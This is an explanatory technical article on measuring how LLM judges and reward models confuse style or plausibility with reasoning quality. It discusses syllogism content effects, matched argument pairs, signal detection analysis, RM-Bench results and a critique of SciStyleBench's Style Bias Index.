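The effect was large in some models. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one. It rejected 98% of the invalid arguments with implausible conclusions but only 67.5% of those with plausible ones. Its content effect was therefore 0.348. Across ten models, the effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 for immediate answers, and from about zero to 0.15 when the models reasoned step by step first.

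Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged a model's activations for arguments it labeled valid and subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid, which gave a validity direction in the model's internal space. They computed a plausibility direction the same way, using statements the model labeled true and false. In the two models they describe in most detail, the two directions had a similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had a similarity of at most 0.13 to the directions for two unrelated concepts.

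To test whether the two were causally linked and not just correlated, Bertolazzi and colleagues added or subtracted the plausibility direction while a model was judging validity, which often reversed its verdict. Doing the same with the validity direction changed verdicts about truth. They suspect that the overlap comes from training data, because valid arguments in ordinary writing usually have true premises. If so, asking a model judge to consider only the logic may not be enough to stop plausibility from influencing the answer.

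The ten models in that study are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the gap had already nearly disappeared in four of the older models that Poddar and colleagues tested. Plausibility may now matter little when a strong model judges a three-sentence syllogism. It is more likely to matter for people, for small models that answer immediately, and for arguments whose logical form is harder to see.

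A program can even remove plausibility from the task altogether. A 2026 competition on syllogisms, SemEval-2026 Task 11, used 960 examples, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes as balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{content effect})}$$

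Only a system with perfect accuracy and no content effect can score 100. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) managed it on the main English task by translating each syllogism into its logical form and looking that form up in a list of the 24 valid ones. (The competition's content effect also includes differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so it would penalize a system that rejected everything, even if plausibility had no influence on it.)

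Experimenters can also look up the form to confirm that a broken syllogism is invalid, but most everyday arguments have no such form to look up.

### 703 pairs of everyday arguments

The largest attempt covered here to make reasoning pairs from everyday arguments is *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), a student workshop paper from a language-technology conference. Singh wanted to improve programs that detect fallacies, because they often flagged good arguments merely for containing words like "therefore" or sounding authoritative. Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs covering eight kinds of fallacy. Each pair has a good argument and a fallacious counterpart meant to share its topic, structure, length, tone and most of its wording. Singh calls the good arguments "valid", but uses the word loosely to mean well reasoned,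 since many only make their conclusions probable.

Singh reviewed all the pairs by hand to check that the labels were correct and the differences minimal. Two raters then independently labeled the 100 arguments in a random sample of 50 pairs as valid or fallacious. They agreed on 84, for a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.68. That level of agreement is reasonable for fallacies, but it means that in some pairs it is debatable which argument is broken, or whether either is. The raters did not check whether the two arguments in a pair matched in other respects.

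To test the pairs, Singh trained the language model DeBERTa on a set of news comments, with and without the new pairs. The test set had 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half good and half fallacious. About 60% of the good ones contained phrases that might fool a detector, such as "experts say".

| Training data | Good arguments wrongly flagged | Fallacies missed |
|---|---|---|
| News comments only | 64.0% | 16.0% |
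| News comments and pairs | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| News comments and three copies of the pairs | 26.7% | 4.7% |

This is a large improvement, from 96 false alarms among 150 good arguments to 40. But Singh trained each version only once, and results from this kind of training can vary with the random starting point. Singh also didn't include a comparison with unmatched arguments from GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from matching the arguments and how much from having more examples of good reasoning.

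The pairs are less closely matched than described. In one of Singh's examples, the speaker in the good argument says a plant died because it got no sunlight for two weeks, and adds that plants need photosynthesis. In the fallacious argument, the speaker says the plant died shortly after they played rock music, "so the music must have killed it." Both the evidence and the proposed cause change from darkness to music. The speaker also goes from explaining the death by a cause taken as known to inferring the cause from the timing.

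A judge could get this pair right without evaluating any inference. It could rely on the fact that plants need light and can survive rock music, or on the tendency of "shortly after" and "must have" to appear in fallacies. Such differences were almost inevitable because GPT-4 was instructed to write one sentence that "explains a proven causal mechanism" and another that assumes causation because one event followed another.

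A closer match would keep the cause and the conclusion the same:

> I played rock music to ten plants and kept ten similar plants in silence. Only the ten exposed to the music died. So the music probably killed them.

Replacing the middle sentence with "All twenty plants died, including the ten that heard the music" breaks this argument. Both versions have the same odd conclusion, so a judge who rejects it as silly will reject both. Only the original has evidence that the music made a difference. The pair isn't perfectly matched, because the new sentence is slightly longer and reports a different result, but the evidence has to change here.

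Another of Singh's pairs keeps the premise, that a man hasn't eaten in 12 hours, and changes the conclusion from "so he is probably hungry" to "so he must be a terrible guitar player". Besides breaking the inference, the edit makes the conclusion much less plausible and replaces "probably" with "must". A judge who dislikes overconfidence would reject the second version for the word "must" alone.

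Restoring "probably" removes the difference in confidence, and the balancing method from the library example can deal with plausibility. Add a second good argument: "He hasn't practiced in 12 years, so he is probably a terrible guitar player." Swapping the conclusions of the two good arguments gives two bad ones:

- He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he is probably a terrible guitar player.
- He hasn't practiced in 12 years, so he is probably hungry.

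After the swap, each premise and each conclusion appears once in a good argument and once in a bad one. But swapping produces only blatant non sequiturs, which almost any judge will notice. Subtler fallacies are harder to balance and probably more informative. After training on pairs like the plant example, DeBERTa still missed some arguments that relied on timing alone, according to Singh's review of its errors.

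Some arguments in Singh's test set also divided human raters. One rater called "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist" a false choice that ignores agnostics, while another accepted it as true by definition. Anyone writing a weak version of such an argument must first decide what counts as weak.

### Who decides that an argument is weak?

For decades, many psychologists who study persuasion have left this decision to readers. The practice comes from Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, which holds that people who think hard about a message are persuaded mainly by the quality of its arguments, while people who don't think hard rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. Testing the theory requires strong and weak arguments. Petty and Cacioppo defined a message as strong if its arguments produce mostly favorable thoughts in people told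 to think about it, and weak if those thoughts are mostly unfavorable.

O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, describes the recommended procedure. One group rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness. The researcher builds messages from the highest- and lowest-rated arguments, and a second group lists the thoughts they have while reading the messages. A message counts as strong if those thoughts are mostly favorable.

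O'Keefe objects that this defines a message by its effect without identifying the features that cause the effect. Someone who wants to write a strong message learns only that it should contain arguments people react well to. In earlier work, O'Keefe also argued that the theory's main prediction becomes circular. The theory predicts that strong arguments will persuade people who think hard, but this is true by definition if strong arguments are defined as the ones that persuade such people.

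Defenders of the theory have replied that they vary argument strength only to test whether people are paying attention. They argue that if a message's strength affects people's attitudes, those people must have been paying attention, whatever made the arguments strong. That is a fair answer for a study of attention, although it did not persuade O'Keefe. It doesn't help a study of argument judges, because readers may have liked an argument for its style, and a judge who shares that preference will then appear to be good at logic.

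Hahn (2020) argues in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that a pretest shows that a particular group found an argument strong, but not that the group was right. Fallacies, for example, are bad arguments that often convince people. O'Keefe draws a comparison with length. If readers fail to notice that one message is longer than another, nobody concludes that the researcher miscounted the words. Likewise, a survey cannot settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

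Pretested strong and weak arguments can differ in many ways at once. Petty and Cacioppo's best-known set has 18 arguments for making university students pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate. One strong argument is that grades rose by 31% at a university that introduced the exam and by only 8% at comparable universities without it. Another is that the exam would lead to higher starting salaries. One weak argument is that the exam would make students more anxious.

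*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) evaluated all 18 with a checklist of critical questions, such as whether an effect might have another explanation. The strong arguments did better by this independent standard, with 3% of the answers about them negative, compared with 25% for the weak ones. Their promised effects were more likely to follow from the exam, and none was undesirable. Someone who prefers the strong arguments might therefore be responding to better reasoning or to a more attractive outcome.

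Other experiments have the same problem. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) examined weak arguments from actual persuasion studies. Some described less favorable consequences than the strong arguments did, some described consequences irrelevant to the participants, and some described undesirable consequences. The last kind are effectively arguments for the other side, so rejecting them doesn't show that a judge can detect a faulty inference. The paper recommends instead using normative criteria, which are standards for what ought to convince people.

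The 2002 study tried this in an experiment. The researchers wrote a message promoting an oral exam for graduates, with three benefits that stayed the same in both versions: better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. The weak version damaged only the support for each benefit:

- It mentioned that the university whose grades had risen had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.
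- It attributed the claim about better teaching to one teacher instead of the education ministry.
- It supported the claim about salaries with one hotel and catering school instead of two universities.

Sixty Dutch students each read one version. Their attitudes did not differ detectably between the strong and weak versions, even among students who expected to take the exam themselves. Only two of the 302 positive or negative thoughts the students listed about the message mentioned the flaws.

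If quality is defined by readers' reactions, the weak arguments were no weaker than the strong ones, and the experiment failed to vary quality. Under the independent standard, they were weaker and the students didn't notice. A test of judges needs the second interpretation, because only that one allows readers to be wrong. The result is fairly weak evidence, though, because only 15 students read each of the four combinations of argument strength and personal relevance, too few to detect a modest effect. Hoeken concludes in *The impact of argument strength in health communication* that arguments that better meet normative criteria are more convincing, but that the differences are relatively small and appear only when people pay attention.

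Labels based on one group's judgments may also not hold for another group. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested ten language models on arguments that a 2013 political study had labeled strong or weak. Seven models answered often enough to analyze. Only two of these gave ratings that partly followed the labels on oil drilling, and only one did on an immigration bill. Pate and colleagues conclude that the models can't accurately assess the strength of arguments. That may be true, but unless an independent standard supports the labels, the mismatch shows only that the models disagreed with the 2013 study.

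For deductive arguments, the standard can be validity. There is less agreement about everyday arguments. Hoffmann and Catrambone offer eight criteria for objectively bad arguments, with instructions for applying them. Hahn prefers probability theory, partly because the same form of argument can be good or bad depending on its content. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is weak. "This drug is safe, because trials have found no side effects" has a similar form but can be strong, and it is stronger after fifty careful trials than after one. The key quantity is how diagnostic the evidence is, which one can express as a ratio:

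$$\text{diagnosticity} = \frac{P(\text{evidence, if the conclusion is true})}{P(\text{evidence, if the conclusion is false})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is irrelevant, and a higher ratio means that it supports the conclusion more strongly. People may disagree about the probabilities, but an experimenter can reduce the disagreement by stating them in the argument:

> Ten branches lost their evening hours, and nine of them lost visitors. Ten branches kept their evening hours, and one of them lost visitors. Oakfield is one of these twenty branches, and it lost visitors. So Oakfield probably lost its evening hours.

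The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Of the ten branches that lost visitors, nine had lost their evening hours, so the conclusion has a 90% chance of being true. Changing "one of them" to "nine of them" lowers the ratio to 1 and the chance to 50%, so "probably" is no longer justified. This one-word change breaks the reasoning but leaves the style and the conclusion the same.

Neither version is deductively valid, because Oakfield could be an exception in both. A judge who is asked whether the conclusion must be true should reject both versions, and one who is asked how well the evidence supports it should prefer the first. The invalid arguments in the library set can still provide some support for their conclusions, so a judge who gives them partial credit hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The experimenter therefore has to ask the judge about the property that the edit was meant to break.

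The wording of the question can greatly change how often a judge wrongly flags good arguments. In Singh's tests, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters flagged 74% of them when asked simply whether each had a logical fallacy. When the instructions briefly defined the two possible answers as logically sound reasoning and reasoning with a flaw, it flagged 18.7%.

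## Crossing the two changes and measuring each effect

A judge can assess logic well in plain prose and badly in ornate prose. A crossed design, which includes all four combinations of style and validity, will reveal this difference, but style pairs alone won't, and neither will reasoning pairs that all share one style.

### Three effects from four scores

Suppose a judge scores many such sets of four on a scale from 1 to 10, with these average results:

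| | Valid | Invalid | Valid minus invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| **Ornate** | 7.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| **Ornate minus plain** | 0.8 | 2.2 | |

Let $V_P$ and $V_O$ be the average scores of the plain and ornate valid arguments, and $I_P$ and $I_O$ those of the invalid ones. The reasoning effect is the average advantage of valid arguments over invalid ones in the same style:

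$$\text{reasoning effect} = \frac{(V_P - I_P) + (V_O - I_O)}{2} = \frac{3.0 + 1.6}{2} = 2.3$$

The style effect is the average advantage of ornate arguments over plain ones with the same reasoning:

$$\text{style effect} = \frac{(V_O - V_P) + (I_O - I_P)}{2} = \frac{0.8 + 2.2}{2} = 1.5$$

The interaction is how much more ornament helps an invalid argument than a valid one:

$$\text{interaction} = (I_O - I_P) - (V_O - V_P) = 2.2 - 0.8 = 1.4$$

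Ornament nearly halves the credit that this judge gives for good reasoning, since validity adds 3.0 points in plain prose but only 1.6 in ornate prose. The average effects alone would look fairly reassuring, because validity raises the score more than ornament does. Testing only valid arguments would have shown a style effect of just 0.8 points.

Interactions need careful handling because the scoring scale can produce them. The plain valid argument scored 7.0, which is 3 points below the maximum, and the plain invalid argument scored 6 points below it. If ornament raised every score by a third of its distance from 10, it would add 1 point to the valid argument and 2 to the invalid one. The interaction would be 1 point even though the judge treated both arguments alike.

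Interactions also take more data to measure. If the random errors in the four averages are independent and equally large, the error in the interaction is twice the error in the reasoning effect or the style effect. Halving that error requires four times as many arguments.

### Judges that look unbiased because they notice nothing

A judge who gives every argument about 6, whatever its style or reasoning, has a style effect of zero and would look perfectly unbiased in a test made only of style pairs. The judge's reasoning effect is also zero, so the scores are useless for telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

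Something close to this happened in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026), which tested an eight-billion-parameter model that chooses between two answers by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The model chose the right answer 47.5% to 59.3% of the time across four collections of pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

The model, called CLM, showed little preference for longer or shorter answers. It chose the longer answer 47.6% of the time overall and 45.3% of the time when the shorter answer was right. Nandakishore compared it with a reward model, a model trained to score answers, usually so that another model can learn from the scores. The reward model chose the longer answer 48.1% of the time overall but only 8.2% of the time when the shorter answer was right.

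The reward model's shift of 39.9 percentage points is a better result than CLM's shift of 2.3 points, because it came from choosing the right answers. The abstract nevertheless lists CLM's shift among the properties that work, though Nandakishore acknowledges in the body of the paper that correctness affects CLM's choices almost as little as length does.

### Sensitivity and leniency

When a judge only accepts or rejects arguments, ornament could make it worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or it could make it more likely to accept both. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones in plain prose, and 93% and 31% in ornate prose. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 68 percentage points to 62, and the share of correct verdicts falls from 84% to 81% (assuming equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments). Ornament seems to have made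 the judge slightly worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, leads to a different conclusion. It assumes that each argument gives the judge an impression of strength, and that the judge accepts the argument if this impression is above a threshold. Impressions vary randomly, with one bell curve for valid arguments and another for invalid ones. Valid arguments make a stronger impression on average, but the two curves overlap, so the judge makes mistakes.

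Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive criterion means that the judge is strict, and a negative one means that the judge is lenient. If $H$ is the share of valid arguments that the judge accepts and $F$ is the share of invalid ones, then

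$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 84% of the curve lies below a point 0.99 standard deviations above the center, so $z(84\%) = 0.99$.

| | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| **Ornate** | 93% | 31% | 1.97 | −0.49 |

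Sensitivity hardly changed, so the judge tells valid arguments from invalid ones almost equally well in both styles, but it is more lenient when the style is ornate. Ornament raised acceptance by 9 percentage points for valid arguments and 15 for invalid ones, but the increases are nearly equal in z-scores, at 0.48 and 0.50. The apparent interaction came from measuring in percentages, which leave less room for an increase above 84% than above 16%.

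These acceptance rates can't show why the judge became more lenient. Ornament may have made every argument seem stronger, or it may have led the judge to accept weaker arguments, and either would produce the same rates.

The same calculation shows how explanations affected the image judges that Cai and colleagues tested. With no explanation, the 14 judges accepted an average of 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones. With a plain explanation, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%. Treating these averages as the results of a single judge gives a sensitivity of 0.54 without the explanation and 0.61 with it, while the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations made the judges more lenient but barely changed their already poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

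Accuracy alone hides such differences. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports each judge's accuracy alongside its leniency, which appears to be the share of its errors that were too generous. On one classification task, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both right about 96% of the time, but Claude's leniency was 82.4% and DeepSeek's was 38.6%, so Claude's errors were mostly too generous and DeepSeek's mostly too strict. This measure of leniency differs from the criterion because it also depends on how many of the test items were bad.

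A judge who accepts every valid argument has an infinite $z(H)$, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to every count of acceptances and rejections. The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, the sensitivity $d'$ can change when only the threshold has moved.

### What conflict pairs can't tell apart

Other judges only choose between two arguments. Conflict pairs seem to be an ideal test for them, because a plain valid argument has to beat an ornate invalid one. In terms of the average scores above, the valid argument's lead is

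$$V_P - I_O = \text{reasoning effect} - \text{style effect} = 2.3 - 1.5 = 0.8$$

The lead shows which effect is larger but not how large either one is. Very different judges can therefore do equally well:

| Judge | Reasoning effect | Style effect | Plain valid minus ornate invalid | Ornate valid minus plain invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at logic, likes ornament | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
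| Weak at logic, ignores ornament | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ignores logic, dislikes ornament | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The third judge is the most troubling because it can pass a test of logic without evaluating the logic. The last column reveals this flaw. Pairing an ornate valid argument with a plain invalid one detects a judge that dislikes ornament, because that judge picks the invalid argument, but it doesn't detect a judge that likes ornament.

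In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on pairs of answers. Every pair had a plain right answer and an elaborate wrong one, and the models chose correctly 65% of the time on average. The models also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Without changing the models, Cao and colleagues calculated which weighting of these attributes best predicted the right answers, then applied it to held-out pairs.

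Accuracy rose to 94%, but the models' judgments of the attributes were the same as before, so the models had not become better at finding errors. Cao and colleagues explain that the clear differences in style made the right answers easy to predict. Any weighting that favored the plainer answer would have done well.

### RM-Bench's nine pairings

Cao and colleagues took their pairs from RM-Bench, a test of reward models that also includes the pairings needed to detect a judge that merely prefers a plain style. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. The texts are answers to prompts rather than arguments, and the judge has to choose the correct answer or, for safety prompts, the appropriate one. Of the four subjects, mathematics is probably the closest to a test of reasoning.

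GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer to most prompts, so a judge can't succeed by recognizing which model wrote better. For general knowledge, the team prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people checked that it had. For mathematics and programming, the team generated several answers to each prompt and used answer keys and automated tests to pick one right answer and one wrong one.

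These answers were long and had headings, bullet points and other formatting. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarized that to make a concise version. The result is three right answers and three wrong answers to each prompt, which form nine pairs:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
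| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal pairs correspond to reasoning pairs because both sides have the same style. Hard pairs are conflict pairs, and in Easy pairs the right answer is also the more elaborate one. A judge who ignores style should score about the same on all three. A judge who likes elaborate answers should score higher on Easy than on Hard, and one who likes plain answers should score higher on Hard.

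The first invented judge, with a reasoning effect of 2.3 and a style effect of 1.5, shows how differences in scores turn into differences in accuracy. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. In the two-style version of this test, the judge would get 99.6% of Easy pairs right, 92.7% of Normal pairs and 71.4% of Hard pairs. Style appears to matter much more on Hard pairs only because accuracy on Easy pairs can't rise above 100%.

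RM-Bench's styles differ in content as well as wording. In the general-knowledge section, concise right answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and detailed ones average 351. A concise answer can't contain everything in the detailed one, so the judge may be responding to the extra information. The Normal pairs aren't perfectly matched either, since the detailed wrong answers in that section average 406 tokens, about 16% more than the detailed right ones.

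An example from Liu and colleagues has the same problem. A right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one says that it illustrates quantum entanglement. A reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so the error barely changed the score. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66, but that version also adds a claim about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

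### RM-Bench scores since 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy pairs, 74.7% on Normal pairs and 46.6% on Hard pairs, where guessing would score 50%. On Hard mathematics pairs it scored only 28.4%, so it usually gave the higher score to the more elaborate wrong answer.

SOLAR-10.7B had the highest Hard score among the 20 best models, at 69.4%, but it scored only 57.5% on Easy pairs. It preferred plainer answers, so its high Hard score does not mean it was the model least affected by style. It was also worse than Skywork's model when the styles matched.

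Training can create the same pattern. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to make a reward model less sensitive to style by reweighting its training examples. They estimated how each example would affect performance on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, then chose weights meant to improve Hard performance at the expense of Easy.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
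|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, new weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 17.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, weights based only on length | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | −25.7 |
| Best Skywork-Reward-V2 model (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

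The new weights raised the Hard score by 14.2 points and lowered the Easy score by 14.0, while the Normal score fell slightly. The model became less biased toward elaborate answers but no better at finding errors. The weights based only on length produced the highest Hard score of the three versions by reversing the bias. Wang and colleagues included this version as a comparison and say it overshot.

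The last row shows real improvement because all three scores are high. It comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models trained on a much larger collection of human and AI preferences. The model in this row averaged 96.0%, which Wang and colleagues still listed as the best result in September 2026. A closely related model averaged 92.8%, and in a separate test Nandakishore measured 92.3% for the family's eight-billion-parameter model.

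A judge's average score can still obscure a weakness on one type of pair. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 91.9% on Easy pairs, not far below the 97.0% of the related model that averaged 92.8%. On Hard pairs, it scored 70.1%, compared with 86.5% for the related model.

Researchers were still using RM-Bench in late 2026, and reported a wide range of results:

- *Skill-RM* (2026) gives an average of 89.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose language model, and 91.5% when the same model follows a structured evaluation procedure. It lists GPT-4o at 73.1%.
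- *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a small model that makes decisions without writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 85.4% on Normal pairs to 76.6% on Hard ones, while another judge in the comparison fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Two models from the Laya family scored 34% and 41% on Hard pairs.
- *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) ran four such decision models on all 11,943 pairs in November. Their Hard scores ranged from 73.1% to 82.1%, between 9.1 and 17.0 points below their Easy scores.

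*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also published in November, reports an average of 76.1% and says its model surpasses all open-source reward models across RM-Bench and another benchmark. The comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose smaller models had already scored higher on RM-Bench in 2025.

The 2024 finding that leading reward models do worse than chance on Hard pairs is out of date. Style still affects many judges, especially small or fast ones, but it now lowers the best reward models' scores by only a few points.

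### Fifteen versions of 600 research ideas

RM-Bench asks judges to choose the right answer, but many judgments concern ideas that have no answer key. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, an August 2026 study, introduced SciStyleBench to test how language models score research proposals. The team took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences, covering fields from biology to economics. DeepSeek-V3 generated the rewritten versions, for a total of 15 per idea:

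| Purpose | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reference texts | Original; paraphrase; plain version without rhetoric |
| Change only the style | Verbose; grand narrative; overconfident; emphasis on novelty; emphasis on applications |
| Change the substance | Hollow (support removed); flawed (logical weaknesses added); enriched (information added) |
| Combine changes | Hollow with grand narrative and novelty; flawed and overconfident; enriched and verbose; grand narrative with novelty and applications |

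Only the flawed version is close to a reasoning pair, because the hollow and enriched versions change how much information the judge gets. Human annotators judged that over 90% of a sample of style rewrites kept the scientific substance.

Each judge scored novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity in three settings. In the first, it saw only the proposal. In the second, it also saw the titles and abstracts of papers from a fixed collection in the same field. In the third, it saw the proposal with the titles and abstracts of 50 papers retrieved for that idea. Every version of an idea came with the same papers in the same order, so the choice and order of papers could not give one version an advantage. Each setting had 9,000 texts to judge.

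Ji and colleagues calculated three metrics. The Style Bias Index is meant to measure how much scores change when only the style changes, so lower is better. The Substance Recognition Rate is how often the judge scores the better version higher, comparing enriched with plain, plain with hollow, and plain with flawed. The Adversarial Win Rate is how often, in conflict pairs, a plain, substantial proposal beats a weak one written in persuasive prose.

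Two of the six judges, OpenReviewer and a model from the AI Scientist project, specialized in scientific review. The other four were general-purpose models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. The results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform, since none of the six is among them.

With no papers to consult, the judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
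|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| OpenReviewer | 0.494 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 0.478 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Across all three settings, the four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566 for style bias, 0.504 for substance recognition and 0.554 for conflict pairs, but individual judges differed greatly. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, was the best at recognizing substance, while Llama almost never scored the better version higher.

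Ties count as failures in both rates, so 0.504 doesn't necessarily mean the judge was guessing. A judge that gives every version the same score would get 0, not 0.5. Llama's 0.02 might mean that it preferred the weaker versions, gave many ties, or both.

OpenReviewer came closest to the invented judge who gives everything a 6. When given papers from the fixed collection, it had a style bias of only 0.078, but it scored 0.000 on both substance recognition and conflict pairs. Ji and colleagues call this "score collapse" and warn that low style bias doesn't show that a judge is robust.

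A milder version of the same problem appears in the averages for the general-purpose judges:

| Papers shown | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fixed collection | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Retrieved for the idea | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Retrieving relevant papers more than halved the style bias, but it also made the judges worse at recognizing substance. DeepSeek's style bias fell from 0.487 to 0.202, and its substance recognition fell from 0.76 to 0.40. The papers may have made the judges' scores less responsive to everything in the proposal, including its quality.

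Despite the paper's title, the judges did not do worse when weak ideas had persuasive prose. On average, the Adversarial Win Rate was slightly higher than the Substance Recognition Rate, though one might expect it to be lower if such prose helped weak ideas. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prose, because the recognition rate also includes the pairs of enriched and plain versions, which may be harder to tell apart. A breakdown by type of pair would help settle the question.

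To improve the judges, Ji and colleagues also trained a small add-on model, SciStyleExtractor, to generate a description of each proposal's style and an instruction to the judge not to reward it. The general-purpose judges' average style bias fell only from 0.566 to 0.501, but substance recognition rose from 0.504 to 0.759 and the Adversarial Win Rate from 0.554 to 0.899. Prompting the judges to think about style, without the add-on model, had little effect, with averages of 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571 on the same three measures.

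Conflict pairs were also misleading in another approach, in which a large language model described the style. With these descriptions, Qwen3.5-4B judged every conflict pair correctly, up from 90%. Yet its style bias doubled from 0.639 to 1.279, and its substance recognition fell from 0.800 to 0.497. Ji and colleagues suggest that the judge overcorrected. It had probably learned from the descriptions to mark down showy prose, which is always correct in conflict pairs, where the showy proposal is the weaker one.

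### What the Style Bias Index measures

The index compares three scores for each idea: $J_{\text{styled}}$ for a version in the style under test, $J_{\text{plain}}$ for the plain version, and $J_{\text{para}}$ for the paraphrase, which serves as a control for the effects of rewriting. It is the average, over all ideas and all five criteria, of

$$\left| (J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{plain}}) \right|$$

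Ji and colleagues describe the plain version as the neutral reference. But its score is subtracted from both parts, so it cancels:

$$\left| (J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{plain}}) \right| = \left| J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{para}} \right|$$

The index is the average distance between the scores of the styled version and the paraphrase, so changing the plain version's score from 2 to 9 would not affect it.

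Using the paraphrase as the reference is reasonable. The trouble comes from ignoring the direction of each difference before averaging. Suppose a judge has no preference between the styles, but its scores vary randomly. The styled version will sometimes score higher and sometimes lower, and these differences would cancel in an ordinary average. In the index, they all count as bias. If each score has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected index is

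$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

Noise with a standard deviation of half a point would produce an index of 0.56 without any style bias, almost the same as the general-purpose judges' average of 0.566. The index therefore can't rule out the possibility that their measured bias was only noise. Even a judge that always gives the same text the same score could produce a similar effect if it reacts unpredictably to small changes in wording.

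Keeping the plus and minus signs would solve most of this problem. Over 600 ideas, random errors of half a point would usually leave an average difference of about 0.03 on any one criterion. But averaging signed differences can also cancel real effects, if a grand narrative helps some proposals and hurts others. An experimenter could detect these hidden effects by having the judge score two paraphrases of each idea. The average distance between the two scores shows how large the index would be without a change of style, and an index above that level is better evidence of style bias.

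The average also includes criteria that style ought to affect. Clarity had the highest style bias of the five, at 1.185, followed by feasibility at 0.702. A verbose proposal may be less clear than a concise one, so a lower clarity score could be correct. A change in the feasibility score is harder to justify if the plan is the same.

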